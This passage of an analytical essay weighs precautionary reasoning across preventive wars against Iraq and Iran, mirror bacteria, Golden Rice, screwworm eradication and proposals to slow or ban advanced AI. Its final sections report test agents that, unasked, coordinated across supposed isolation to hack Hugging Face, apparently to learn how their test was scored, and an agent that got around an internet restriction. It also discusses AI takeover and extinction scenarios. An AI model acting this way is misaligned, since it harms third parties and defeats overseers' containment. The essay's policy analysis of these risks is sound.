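The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 is the closest a modern democracy has come to the elimination form, because it removed a government for what that government might later do or give to terrorists. But the administration's public case was that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, not that there was a 1 percent chance of a threat. Just Security points out that the administration's formal legal argument was that Iraq had broken the terms of a Security Council ceasefire resolution, so the legal case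 did not rely on prevention either.

The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States and its allies sent to look for weapons of mass destruction, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Searchers found only a few old chemical shells. The group concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to resume some of this work once sanctions ended, so the fear about his intentions had some basis. It also found that he had kept others guessing about his weapons partly to deter Iran, and this bluff helped to bring on the American-led invasion.

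Brown University's Costs of War project estimated in 2023 that violence had killed between 280,000 and 315,000 people in Iraq since the invasion, most of them civilians. It put American spending on the wars in Iraq and Syria at about $1.8 trillion, or $2.9 trillion including veterans' care until 2050. Amy Hagopian and colleagues published a household survey in 2013 that also counted indirect deaths, such as those from failing hospitals. They estimated about 405,000 deaths by mid-2011, with a plausible range of 48,000 to 751,000.

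Some of these deaths belong to the later war against the Islamic State, and Saddam would probably have kept killing people had he stayed in power. Even so, a war that kills 300,000 people to remove a 1 percent risk of an attack saves as many lives as it takes, on average, only if that attack would have killed 30 million. The war could also have made an attack more likely. In October 2002 Tenet told Congress that Saddam appeared to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States, but would probably become much less restrained if he thought he could no longer deter an invasion.

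### Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and military leaders, and nine days later the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Just Security reported that Israel told the Security Council it faced an "existential and imminent threat" from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. Israel's ambassador also called the operation a "preventative strike", according to *Are Israel's actions in Iran illegal?*.

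Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, far beyond what power stations need, and the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had just declared it in breach of its obligations. But the agency's director said inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. D'Alessandra describes the American and Israeli position as an appeal to the last window of opportunity and reports that experts disagreed over whether the facts supported it.

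Milanovic called Israel's attack on Iran "almost certainly illegal". The Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) also concluded that the strikes did not qualify as self-defence. According to JusticeInfo's *How the aggression against Iran has been normalised*, the International Commission of Jurists, a non-governmental body, called Israel's use of force a "grave violation". Other lawyers, cited in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, argued that Israel and Iran were already in conflict and that waiting could be catastrophic.

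Several Western governments, including France and Germany, reaffirmed Israel's right to self-defence, and the Security Council did not condemn Israel's attack on Iran, though it had condemned Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq. A court may never rule on whether the attack was legal, since most disputes over the use of force are too political or too large to end up before judges, Milanovic says in Prothom Alo's *Debate rages over legality of Israel's attack on Iran*.

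The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, in a much larger campaign that began by killing the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American officials cited Iran's nuclear programme, its missiles and the armed groups it supports. The evidence of an imminent attack was weaker than in 2025. President Donald Trump had claimed that the earlier strikes "obliterated" the nuclear sites, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said shortly before the war that Iran was not enriching uranium. The head of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned in March, writing that Iran had posed no imminent threat.

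Rubio also said, though he later retracted it, that the United States had to strike first because Israel was going to attack anyway and Iran would then retaliate against American forces. D'Alessandra quotes the legal scholar Eliav Lieblich, who answers that a state can't claim self-defence against retaliation for an attack it is helping to bring about, and that it must first stop helping and use its influence to dissuade its ally.

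In a letter of 10 March, the American ambassador to the UN described the February strikes on Iran as "necessary and proportionate actions" (McBrien, 2026, *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC*). He argued that any judgement of imminence should take account of decades of Iranian misconduct. By April the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, no longer relied on imminence. He argued that the United States and Israel had been in an armed conflict with Iran since at least June 2025, so the February strikes only continued it.

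Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* answers that Trump had himself declared the 2025 war over. It adds that the existence of a conflict doesn't settle whether a state was entitled to start or resume the fighting. This position is stronger because Rubinstein's theory would let two states that had fought once attack each other years later without showing any new danger.

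Grunstein, in *War against Iran*, makes the fullest case that the war was lawful. He points to Iran's naval deployments, missile production and rehearsals of swarm attacks, and argues that it was about to be able to build a bomb. He thinks Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz after the attack confirms that the danger was imminent. But a government whose leader has just been killed may do things it had not planned. The preparations he lists are better evidence, though Iran could also have made them because it expected to be attacked.

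A successful preventive strike weakens the case for another. When the Israeli scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen assessed the 2025 operation, they treated the imminence of the nuclear threat as an important consideration. D'Alessandra quotes their later view that the second war was harder to justify because the first had set Iran's programme back.

It is too early to say whether the strikes have made anyone safer. Nearly 2,000 people died across the region within about a month, by D'Alessandra's account. In June Trump signed an initial agreement under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). By November talks had stalled, and the United States was blockading Iran. Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) quotes a senior European official as saying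 that the campaign had "worsened the nuclear problem rather than solving it". Intelligence reports suggested that much of the uranium was deep inside a site called Pickaxe Mountain, and Iran refused to readmit inspectors during the war.

Trump maintains that he would strike Iran again because it "cannot be allowed to have a nuclear weapon", according to JNS's *Trump wants 'real deal' with Tehran that is 'acceptable to me'*. Supporters can point out that Iran has not shown that it has one, and nobody knows what it would have built without the attacks. *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume* (Rai, 2026) reports that in late November Trump said he would hit Pickaxe Mountain if strikes resumed, while acknowledging that "we haven't seen any real activity there".

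### Who may be harmed

A calculation of expected deaths leaves out who dies. Suppose a strike would kill 1,000 people and remove a 5 percent chance of an attack that would kill 100,000. On average, the strike would save a net 4,000 lives. Killing 1,000 tourists would save as many if it removed the same risk, but hardly anyone would call that self-defence.

In *Killing in War* (2009), the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that people become liable to defensive force when they are morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm. An engineer who knowingly builds a bomb for an aggressive dictator may be responsible in this way, but the children who died when American missiles hit a school in Iran were not. Just Security puts the death toll there at around 170. Likewise, most of the people an AI would kill to prevent a rival system would have had no part in building it.

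Some philosophers think you may kill someone in self-defense even if he is not responsible for the threat he poses. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that you may kill an innocent man who is falling on you if that is the only way to save your life. Her argument gives little support to preventive strikes, because the falling man is already a threat, while the target of a preventive strike may never become one.

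Necessity requires more than choosing the plan with the fewest expected deaths. It can also require a state to accept burdens or risks itself rather than impose them on innocent people. For example, keeping inspectors and patrols in place for years may cost more than a week of bombing, but the state that feels threatened pays for them.

War must also be a last resort. A workable test is whether any peaceful option still has a reasonable chance of success. As Walzer observes, a state can't be required to try everything first, because there is always something else to try, such as another round of talks. UN inspectors were working in Iraq until days before the invasion and had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Omani mediators expected technical talks with Iran to continue the week after the February attack. Neither government had run out of alternatives when it attacked, although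 the United States claimed in its letter that peaceful measures had been exhausted, and a state can use negotiations to gain time.

A defender of prevention may reply that violating rights is justified when enough lives are at stake. Walzer agrees in extreme cases, which he calls supreme emergencies. He thinks Britain may have faced one in 1940, when it stood almost alone against Nazi Germany and had few ways to fight back other than bombing cities. But he requires the danger to be monstrous and close, so his exception would not excuse killing innocent people over a threat that might appear in ten years.

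## What separates justified precaution from overreach?

Imminence, which lawyers demand before a military strike, would be the wrong test for most ordinary precautions. A regulator may be right to restrict a pesticide whose harm would appear only in 20 years, because the harm might be irreversible by then. But she still needs a way to tell when a restriction goes too far. The philosophers Daniel Steel and Stephen Gardiner have each proposed tests for this, and the European Commission has written its own for officials.

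### Precautions that pass their own test

Steel begins with the rule that officials should not use a decision procedure that would make them wait until the science is settled. The rule limits only the choice of procedure, so it doesn't tell an agency whether to allow 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion of arsenic in drinking water. Steel thinks cost-benefit analysis breaks this rule when officials use nothing else, because it supports a precaution only after someone has shown that the expected benefits exceed the expected costs.

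The agency then decides what kind of harm counts, how much evidence it needs and how it will respond. Under one version of the rule, which Boyer-Kassem quotes, the agency should phase out or restrict an activity if "a scientifically plausible mechanism exists" by which the activity could lead to a catastrophe. Burning coal meets this condition because physicists can explain how carbon dioxide traps heat. The possibility that lighting a cigarette could wake a demon doesn't count, because nobody can explain how it would happen.

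Steel's next requirement is consistency. The version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. For example, a carbon tax would reduce the world's output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 percent by 2050, but Steel sees little reason to think that this would cause an economic catastrophe, so the version that supports the tax doesn't also forbid it. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is harder to defend this way. Its supporters could explain how Iraqi weapons might reach terrorists, but its opponents could explain just as plausibly how an invasion might set off a regional war. If every version that recommends the invasion also forbids it, the principle can't justify it.

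Steel also requires efficiency, which means officials should choose the least costly of several consistent precautions. For example, they shouldn't close a factory when a filter would be enough.

The consistency test is useful but easy to manipulate, because officials choose which version of it to apply. A government that wanted a war could set the standard of evidence just low enough to count its fears about the enemy but still exclude fears about the war. To prevent this, it would have to set the standard first and then look equally hard for evidence of both dangers.

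In his review of Steel's book, Neil Manson also complains that Steel counts the same harm two or three times. A government would tell its regulators to favour caution, scientists would assess a genetically modified crop by cautious standards, and the regulators would then apply a cautious rule to the result. For example, if scientists double their estimate of a risk to be safe, and regulators halve the risk they will accept, the crop faces a standard four times as strict as usual. Another complaint is that Steel never properly defines "catastrophe" or "irreversible", so officials can't tell how a catastrophe for health compares with one for the economy.

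### When to look only at the worst case

Gardiner starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the rule with an example of Hansson's. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding an iron compound would save it. The compound would also harm animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the possible results are:

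| | The iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favors doing nothing, because −12 is better than −17. It would do so even if the scientists were 99 percent sure the iron would work. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each option with the best choice in each column. Adding iron falls short by at most 5 and doing nothing by as much as 7, so this rule favors adding iron. Each rule has defenders who consider it the right interpretation of precaution.

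Gardiner avoids the absurd results by using maximin only under four conditions, which he adapts from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The decision-maker cares little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so only credible threats count.

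The lake doesn't meet these conditions, because doing nothing guarantees only an outcome no worse than a dead lake. In Gardiner's everyday example, a homeowner should buy fire insurance if they can't say how likely a fire is, would hardly miss the premium, and couldn't afford to lose the house.

Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. Many other rules would give the same answer in those cases, so the cases don't show what to do when a condition fails, and in practice at least one usually does. *There is no core to precaution* goes further, arguing from practices in navigation that no single rule can capture what being careful involves. Still, an easy case can be worth identifying if people might get it wrong, and mirror bacteria are close to being an easy case.

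### Seven questions

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) contains guidelines for officials who have reasonable grounds for concern but can't yet measure the risk. Their measures have to fit the level of protection society has chosen and "must not aim at zero risk". Officials should consider milder means, such as tighter controls, though a total ban is sometimes the only possible response. They should also treat comparable risks alike, wherever a product comes from, and give health more weight than economic interests.

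Officials must review their measures as the science develops. The Commission sets no general time limit, and a measure can continue as long as the data are inconclusive and the risk seems too high. A temporary ban could last indefinitely without further research, which is why the Commission expects research to continue.

Combined, the three proposals lead to seven questions:

| Question | Main disagreement |
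|---|---|
| Mechanism: can anyone explain how the harm would happen? | Whether to act against types of harm that nobody can yet explain |
| Evidence: what supports the explanation? | How much is enough, and who must provide it |
| Severity: how bad would the harm be, and could people reverse it? | What counts as catastrophic or irreversible |
| Counter-risks: what harm could the precaution do, judged by the same standard? | Whether harms from acting count more than harms from not acting |
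| Cost: what would people give up? | How to compare money with health and lives |
| Less drastic means: would something milder work? | How much extra risk to accept in return |
| Review: what finding would end or tighten the precaution? | Whether it should lapse if no new evidence appears |

The disputes about evidence and cost matter most. Companies usually want the authorities to prove harm, while many environmentalists want companies to prove safety. The Commission notes that laws requiring approval before sale already put the burden of proof on companies, but it rejects making this a general rule. On cost, Stefánsson's theorems still apply to anyone who trades a risk of catastrophe against ordinary benefits.

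The answers also depend on one another. Weak evidence can justify an easy precaution against a terrible harm, as in the pistol example, but a burdensome precaution needs better evidence.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life mostly uses only one form of each. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down more slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of reversed molecules. Nobody has made one, and evolution couldn't produce one from existing life because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

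In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, the scientists published a 299-page technical report with the article, and several of them had previously considered creating mirror organisms a long-term goal.

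The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains why mirror bacteria could be dangerous. Immune systems and the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check all evolved to recognise natural bacteria. They might all fail against mirror bacteria, which could then infect people, animals and crops and spread like an invasive species. Most antibiotics wouldn't work either. Researchers might develop new drugs for people, but they probably couldn't protect every other species at risk.

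The evidence for this comes from known biology and experiments on molecules, since there are no mirror organisms to study. It is also mixed. According to a UK government note, reversed molecules might stop the bacteria from invading cells, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger. Mirror bacteria would also find fewer nutrients they could use. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a September 2025 workshop where experts held a range of views. One of them said that much of the evidence needed to assess the threat was missing.

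Restraint is still justified, because people would give up little. The main suggested benefit of mirror bacteria is that they could manufacture mirror drugs, and the WHO thinks improved chemistry could supply enough of those. Gardiner's conditions therefore hold about as well as they ever do in practice. The precaution also passes Steel's consistency test, since nobody has offered a plausible account of how the absence of mirror bacteria would cause a catastrophe.

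Deciding which research to stop is harder. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high, so a ban on the whole field would be overreach. Some scientists would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, the machinery that builds proteins, because it might bring a self-replicating cell within reach. Others at the workshop thought large technical obstacles might remain even then. Stopping short of the ribosome would be safer, but it would also rule out a promising way to make long mirror proteins. At a panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher argued for clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping frameworks that try to anticipate every danger.

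A ban also has to reach everyone. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" with the statement in the title, but reports that prevention is proving difficult. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a plan from the research institute RAND, which warns that some scientists may trust their own containment and some states may want a weapon. RAND recommends that the United States work openly with China, because an agreement only among allies could provoke a race. Glickstein and four RAND colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, think scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to 30 years, so there is still time to prevent it.

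### Golden Rice

Critics of precaution often cite Golden Rice as a case where caution has led to deaths. White rice contains no vitamin A, and by a long-standing World Health Organization estimate, 250,000 to 500,000 children go blind each year because they lack it. Half of them die within a year of losing their sight. In 2000, Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and colleagues reported that they had genetically modified rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Two decades later, almost no farmers were growing the rice.

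The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014) estimated in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* that India lost 1.4 million life years through about ten years of delay, assuming the rice was available from the early 2000s. They also calculated that the delay would make sense only if the government believed the rice had hidden costs of at least $199 million a year.

The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that activists were not to blame for the delay, because breeders still had no variety ready for farmers. The first Golden Rice contained only 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram. A 2005 version contained up to 37, but in Philippine trials a leading line yielded less than local varieties, and the breeders had to switch to another. If nobody could have supplied a good variety during the decade that Wesseler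 and Zilberman studied, caution was not responsible for any of the 1.4 million life years lost.

Potrykus blames regulation instead. Strict rules can slow breeding as well as approval because they make it expensive to test many lines outdoors, so it is hard to say how much of the delay was technical. The benefit is also uncertain. In 2006, Alexander Stein and colleagues estimated that the rice could reduce the harm from vitamin A deficiency in India by about 9 to 59 percent, depending on how many people ate it and how well it worked.

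It is easier to blame caution for the later delays to Golden Rice. By 2018, regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had raised no safety objection to it as food. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, but in April 2024 the country's Court of Appeals ordered a halt until government agencies submitted proof of safety.

That order is hard to justify. Nobody has described a plausible way the rice would cause a catastrophe. Too much vitamin A is poisonous, but the body limits how much it makes from beta-carotene. The new genes could spread to neighbouring rice, which matters to organic farmers, but growers can reduce the risk by separating their fields. There is much better evidence for the risk that more children will go blind and die without the rice. Requiring proof of safety would also count against the ban, because nobody has proved that withholding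 the rice is safe.

Vitamin capsules reduce the harm the ban does, as long as they reach the children who need them. They are another reason not to treat the 1.4 million figure as a count of the ban's victims, though they don't make the ban reasonable.

### Making a harmful species extinct

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of cattle, deer and sometimes people. The larvae eat living flesh and can kill the animal. The US Department of Agriculture estimates that keeping the fly out saves American livestock producers about $900 million a year.

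Since the 1950s, governments have fought the fly by breeding it in factories, sterilising it with radiation and releasing it. Wild females usually mate only once, so one that mates with a sterile male has no offspring. The United States declared the fly eradicated in 1966, though it came back for some years. Panama declared it eradicated in 2006. Planes then released sterile flies near the Colombian border to keep the wild ones in South America. In 2023 this barrier failed, and Panama's cases rose from about 25 a year to more than 6,500. By September 2025 the fly was within 70 miles of Texas.

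In May 2025, Gregory Kaebnick, James Collins and colleagues discussed in *Science* whether people should ever use genetic engineering to make a species extinct. One possible tool is a gene drive, a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit instead of the usual half. A drive that made females infertile could spread until the species died out. Kaebnick and his colleagues considered the screwworm, a malaria mosquito and invasive rodents, and concluded that deliberate extinction might be acceptable, but only extremely rarely.

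Eradicating the screwworm resembles the elimination form of unlimited precaution, but the screwworm is already doing harm. The elimination form would also require eradicating a related fly that eats only dead flesh, because that fly could conceivably start eating living flesh.

The answers to the seven questions support removing the screwworm from North America again, because sterile flies have worked there before and people can stop releasing them if something goes wrong. They don't yet support worldwide extinction. A gene drive could spread into countries that had not agreed to it and would be very hard to recall. Deer numbers in Texas grew after the fly disappeared, so its loss elsewhere could also change ecosystems. Scientists could keep a captive colony, which would make the loss less final.

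Waiting has drawbacks too, since animals in South America continue to suffer and the barrier needs millions of sterile flies every week. Extinction would be easier to defend if a serious effort with sterile flies failed in South America and laboratory tests showed that a gene drive stayed within the species.

### When evidence comes too late

All seven questions depend on knowledge that people may not have in time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The warning that chlorofluorocarbons could damage the ozone layer came only in 1974, after about 40 years of production.

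Collingridge recommended small steps, not a ban on whatever is new. He advised avoiding designs that are hard to abandon and learning quickly while mistakes still do little damage. For example, a government could approve a new pesticide in one district and pay for monitoring before farmers elsewhere came to rely on it. This approach requires planning the review from the start.

Proceeding in small steps doesn't help if the first mistake could be impossible to correct. According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary of RAND's plan, containment might become impossible once the first mirror organism is created, and there would be few reliable warning signs. Precautions therefore have to be in place before anyone creates one. But researchers can still gather evidence without creating the organism. Participants in the National Academies workshop suggested testing mirror components in animals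 or in organoids, which are small tissues grown from cells. If immune systems dealt with those components easily, the case for a ban would be weaker.

Evidence about an invention's harms might arrive too late to prevent them. That is a reason to act on less evidence when a harm would be irreversible and someone can explain how it would happen. Without those two conditions, the same argument would justify banning every invention.

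### When nobody can place the threshold

Sometimes more research may not help. In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, McClelland (2026) considers AI systems that might be sentient, meaning that they have experiences that feel good or bad. The philosopher Jonathan Birch recommends proportionate precautions once the chance of sentience is too high to ignore responsibly. McClelland replies that nobody can say with confidence when an AI has reached that point, because theories disagree about the signs of consciousness and even about whether a machine could be conscious. If estimates of the chance of sentience range from 0.1 to 40 percent and the threshold for precautions is 5 percent, a developer can't tell whether her system meets it.

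Some philosophers would avoid the problem by not building AI that might be conscious. Thomas Metzinger has proposed a moratorium, and Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza would avoid creating AI whose consciousness is uncertain. McClelland replies that people can't agree on which systems might be conscious. Some confidently deny that current language models are conscious, while others think the question is open.

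McClelland suggests asking instead whether an AI has valenced states, which would feel good or bad if they were conscious. He compares this with colour vision in sharks. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so biologists can rule out colour experiences without knowing whether sharks are conscious. Similarly, an AI without valenced states couldn't suffer, conscious or not. He would therefore avoid building AI that has such states.

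His objection works against rules that depend on a single probability, but a precaution doesn't always need one. In 2025 Anthropic allowed some of its Claude models to end abusive conversations. Nobody loses much from this, so it is reasonable whether the chance of sentience is 0.1 percent or 40 percent. A ban on a very useful kind of AI would be unreasonable at 0.1 percent but might be justified at 40 percent. The seven questions can't settle cases like the ban, but they do show what people would need to find out.

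McClelland's own proposal may be one of these cases. He admits that advanced AI might require valenced states, so avoiding them could mean giving up its benefits, but he puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims they are required. He also accepts that valence is hard to test for, since a language model may have learned to talk as if it had feelings. But he expects ordinary research to make progress on valence, though not on consciousness, so developers who adopted his precaution would at least have a way to review it.

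## Do proposals to slow or ban advanced AI pass these tests?

McClelland wants to protect AI systems from suffering, but most proposed AI precautions would protect people from AI. These proposals range in strictness from letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies to stopping most research on more capable AI worldwide.

### From evaluators to a treaty

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from an open letter of that July and proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, much the same access as its employees, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Democratic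 governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, but he doesn't want companies to stop training models.

In November he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under it, the government could block models that failed independent safety tests, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and put off training its next model by six weeks.

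On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human abilities and raising the limit as safeguards improve. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

Others want to ban superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would make the ban permanent in the United States. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. The pause would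 cover systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The bill is still in committee, and Sanders plans to revive it in January 2027.

The strictest proposal is a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold. Anyone who owns more than the equivalent of 16 leading AI chips would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The treaty would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.

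### The attack on Hugging Face

Amodei wrote partly because of an attack in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

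This is direct evidence that one kind of loss of control is more than a conceivable danger. The agents cooperated on something their developer had not asked for, and the developer found out too late to prevent it.

The evidence for human extinction is much weaker. The agents already had a hacking task, so it is hard to infer what agents with ordinary jobs would do. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. The incident doesn't support the argument that an AI would remove every possible rival, because the agents weren't attacking Hugging Face as a potential competitor. To kill everyone, an AI would need much greater abilities, a way to withstand organised resistance, and goals that led it to carry on regardless. Researchers can explain how each of these might arise, but nobody has observed them together. Extinction is therefore compatible with known science, and there is some evidence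 for the early steps towards it.

Amodei worries that within six to 12 months, a swarm that is just as misaligned but more capable might be able to take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. People will be able to check that forecast by September 2027, but even if it comes true, the damage would be far from extinction.

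The choice of precaution depends partly on whether the recent hacks came from uncontrollable technology or from negligence across the industry. Better containment might be enough if the cause was negligence, but the case for slowing down is stronger if even careful companies can't contain their agents. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers the difference irrelevant, which may be true of the hacks' political effect.

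OpenAI responded by pausing some training of its latest models for two weeks in August. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models more broadly. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got around a restriction on internet access, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop when it sees a specific danger. They are weaker evidence that a general pause would last, because OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and its competitors did not have to follow. Anews reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards. Punto Informatico notes that Anthropic and its competitors went on announcing more powerful models after Amodei's first essay.

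### Does uncertainty favour caution?

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2023 that nobody can predict the long-term effects of a radical technology. He said that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and that people were right to use fire despite its dangers. He called extinction from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future", and concluded that society should go ahead with developing AI.

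The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what it was going to do, but that would be no reason to relax. Listing 99 harmless things the aliens might want wouldn't reduce the danger to 1 percent, because the possibilities need not be equally likely.

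Past cases don't settle how risky advanced AI is, because the estimate depends on which cases people choose. Alexander notes that none of about a hundred major inventions since agriculture began has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But he also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. His own estimate was 33 percent.

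Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't protect us, but it isn't evidence of danger either. His suggestion that total uncertainty about a statement means a probability of 50 percent doesn't help, because extinction, a golden age and business as usual can't all have a 50 percent chance. Cowen also makes a better point, which Alexander's reply doesn't refute. Destruction is easier to describe than the many adjustments by which a society copes, so people who spend a long time imagining the future may become more pessimistic whatever the truth is. That is a good reason to discount a vivid story, but not an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

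Some lawyers think uncertainty is a reason to regulate. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) recommends choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin, when a new technology brings a substantial but unmeasured risk of catastrophe. Tokson argues that AI poses such a risk because most experts in one survey put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10 percent or more. The survey that Jones cited shows that such majorities depend on how the question is worded.

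AI also fails Gardiner's condition that people care little about the gains they give up by being cautious, because many people care a great deal about the cancer cures it might bring. The worst case under a ban might also be no better than the worst case without one, because another country could ignore the ban and secretly build a dangerous system. Tokson's own recommendation, SB 1047, is easier to defend. The California bill would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

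Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about how likely extinction is. They base this duty on the human right to life combined with the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law.

They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content, so a court might not accept this duty. Their argument also starts from general agreement that the risk is "non-zero", which is true of almost any technology. If that were enough to trigger the duty, states would have to take almost unlimited precautions. But the duty is only to reduce the risk, and a government could argue that requiring evaluators was enough. The argument therefore supports some action on AI but doesn't show that a ban is necessary.

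### When nobody trusts the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can count past car accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from known laws. Nobody has a record of similar extinctions or a tested theory for calculating the chance of this one, so an expert's numerical estimate is mostly a guess. They also hold that a state should not restrict freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".

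Tokson answers that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. He also thinks people can estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities that AI becomes more capable than humans, that its goals conflict with human goals, and that the weaker species then dies out. There is some evidence for each part. AI already beats people at chess and Go, existing systems have pursued goals their designers did not intend, and humans have driven many other species extinct.

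Splitting the risk into parts makes it easier to see where people disagree, but it doesn't make the result reliable. Suppose reasonable estimates of the three parts range from 20 to 90 percent, from 10 to 80 percent, and from 1 to 50 percent. Their product could then be anywhere from 0.02 to 36 percent. A government might change its whole economy in response to a 36 percent risk, but would hardly change its budget for a 0.02 percent risk.

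Unreliable estimates also can't show that the risk is small. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, says he thinks that with stakes this high, people should need very strong evidence before they conclude there is nothing to worry about. He says he has found no such evidence.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as an alternative for governments that don't know the probability. This means preparing society to withstand and recover from many kinds of failure. Governments could strengthen computer security and public health, require companies to report incidents, and protect whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this to restricting powerful AI to a few approved organisations, which they think would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of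 those organisations failed.

Most of these measures would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone's survival, so they more easily pass a test of counter-risks and cost than a ban does. But they work best if AI develops slowly and people can recover from early mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to spread over decades, while Amodei says progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, because AI now helps build its successors. Resilience would also do little against an irreversible first mistake.

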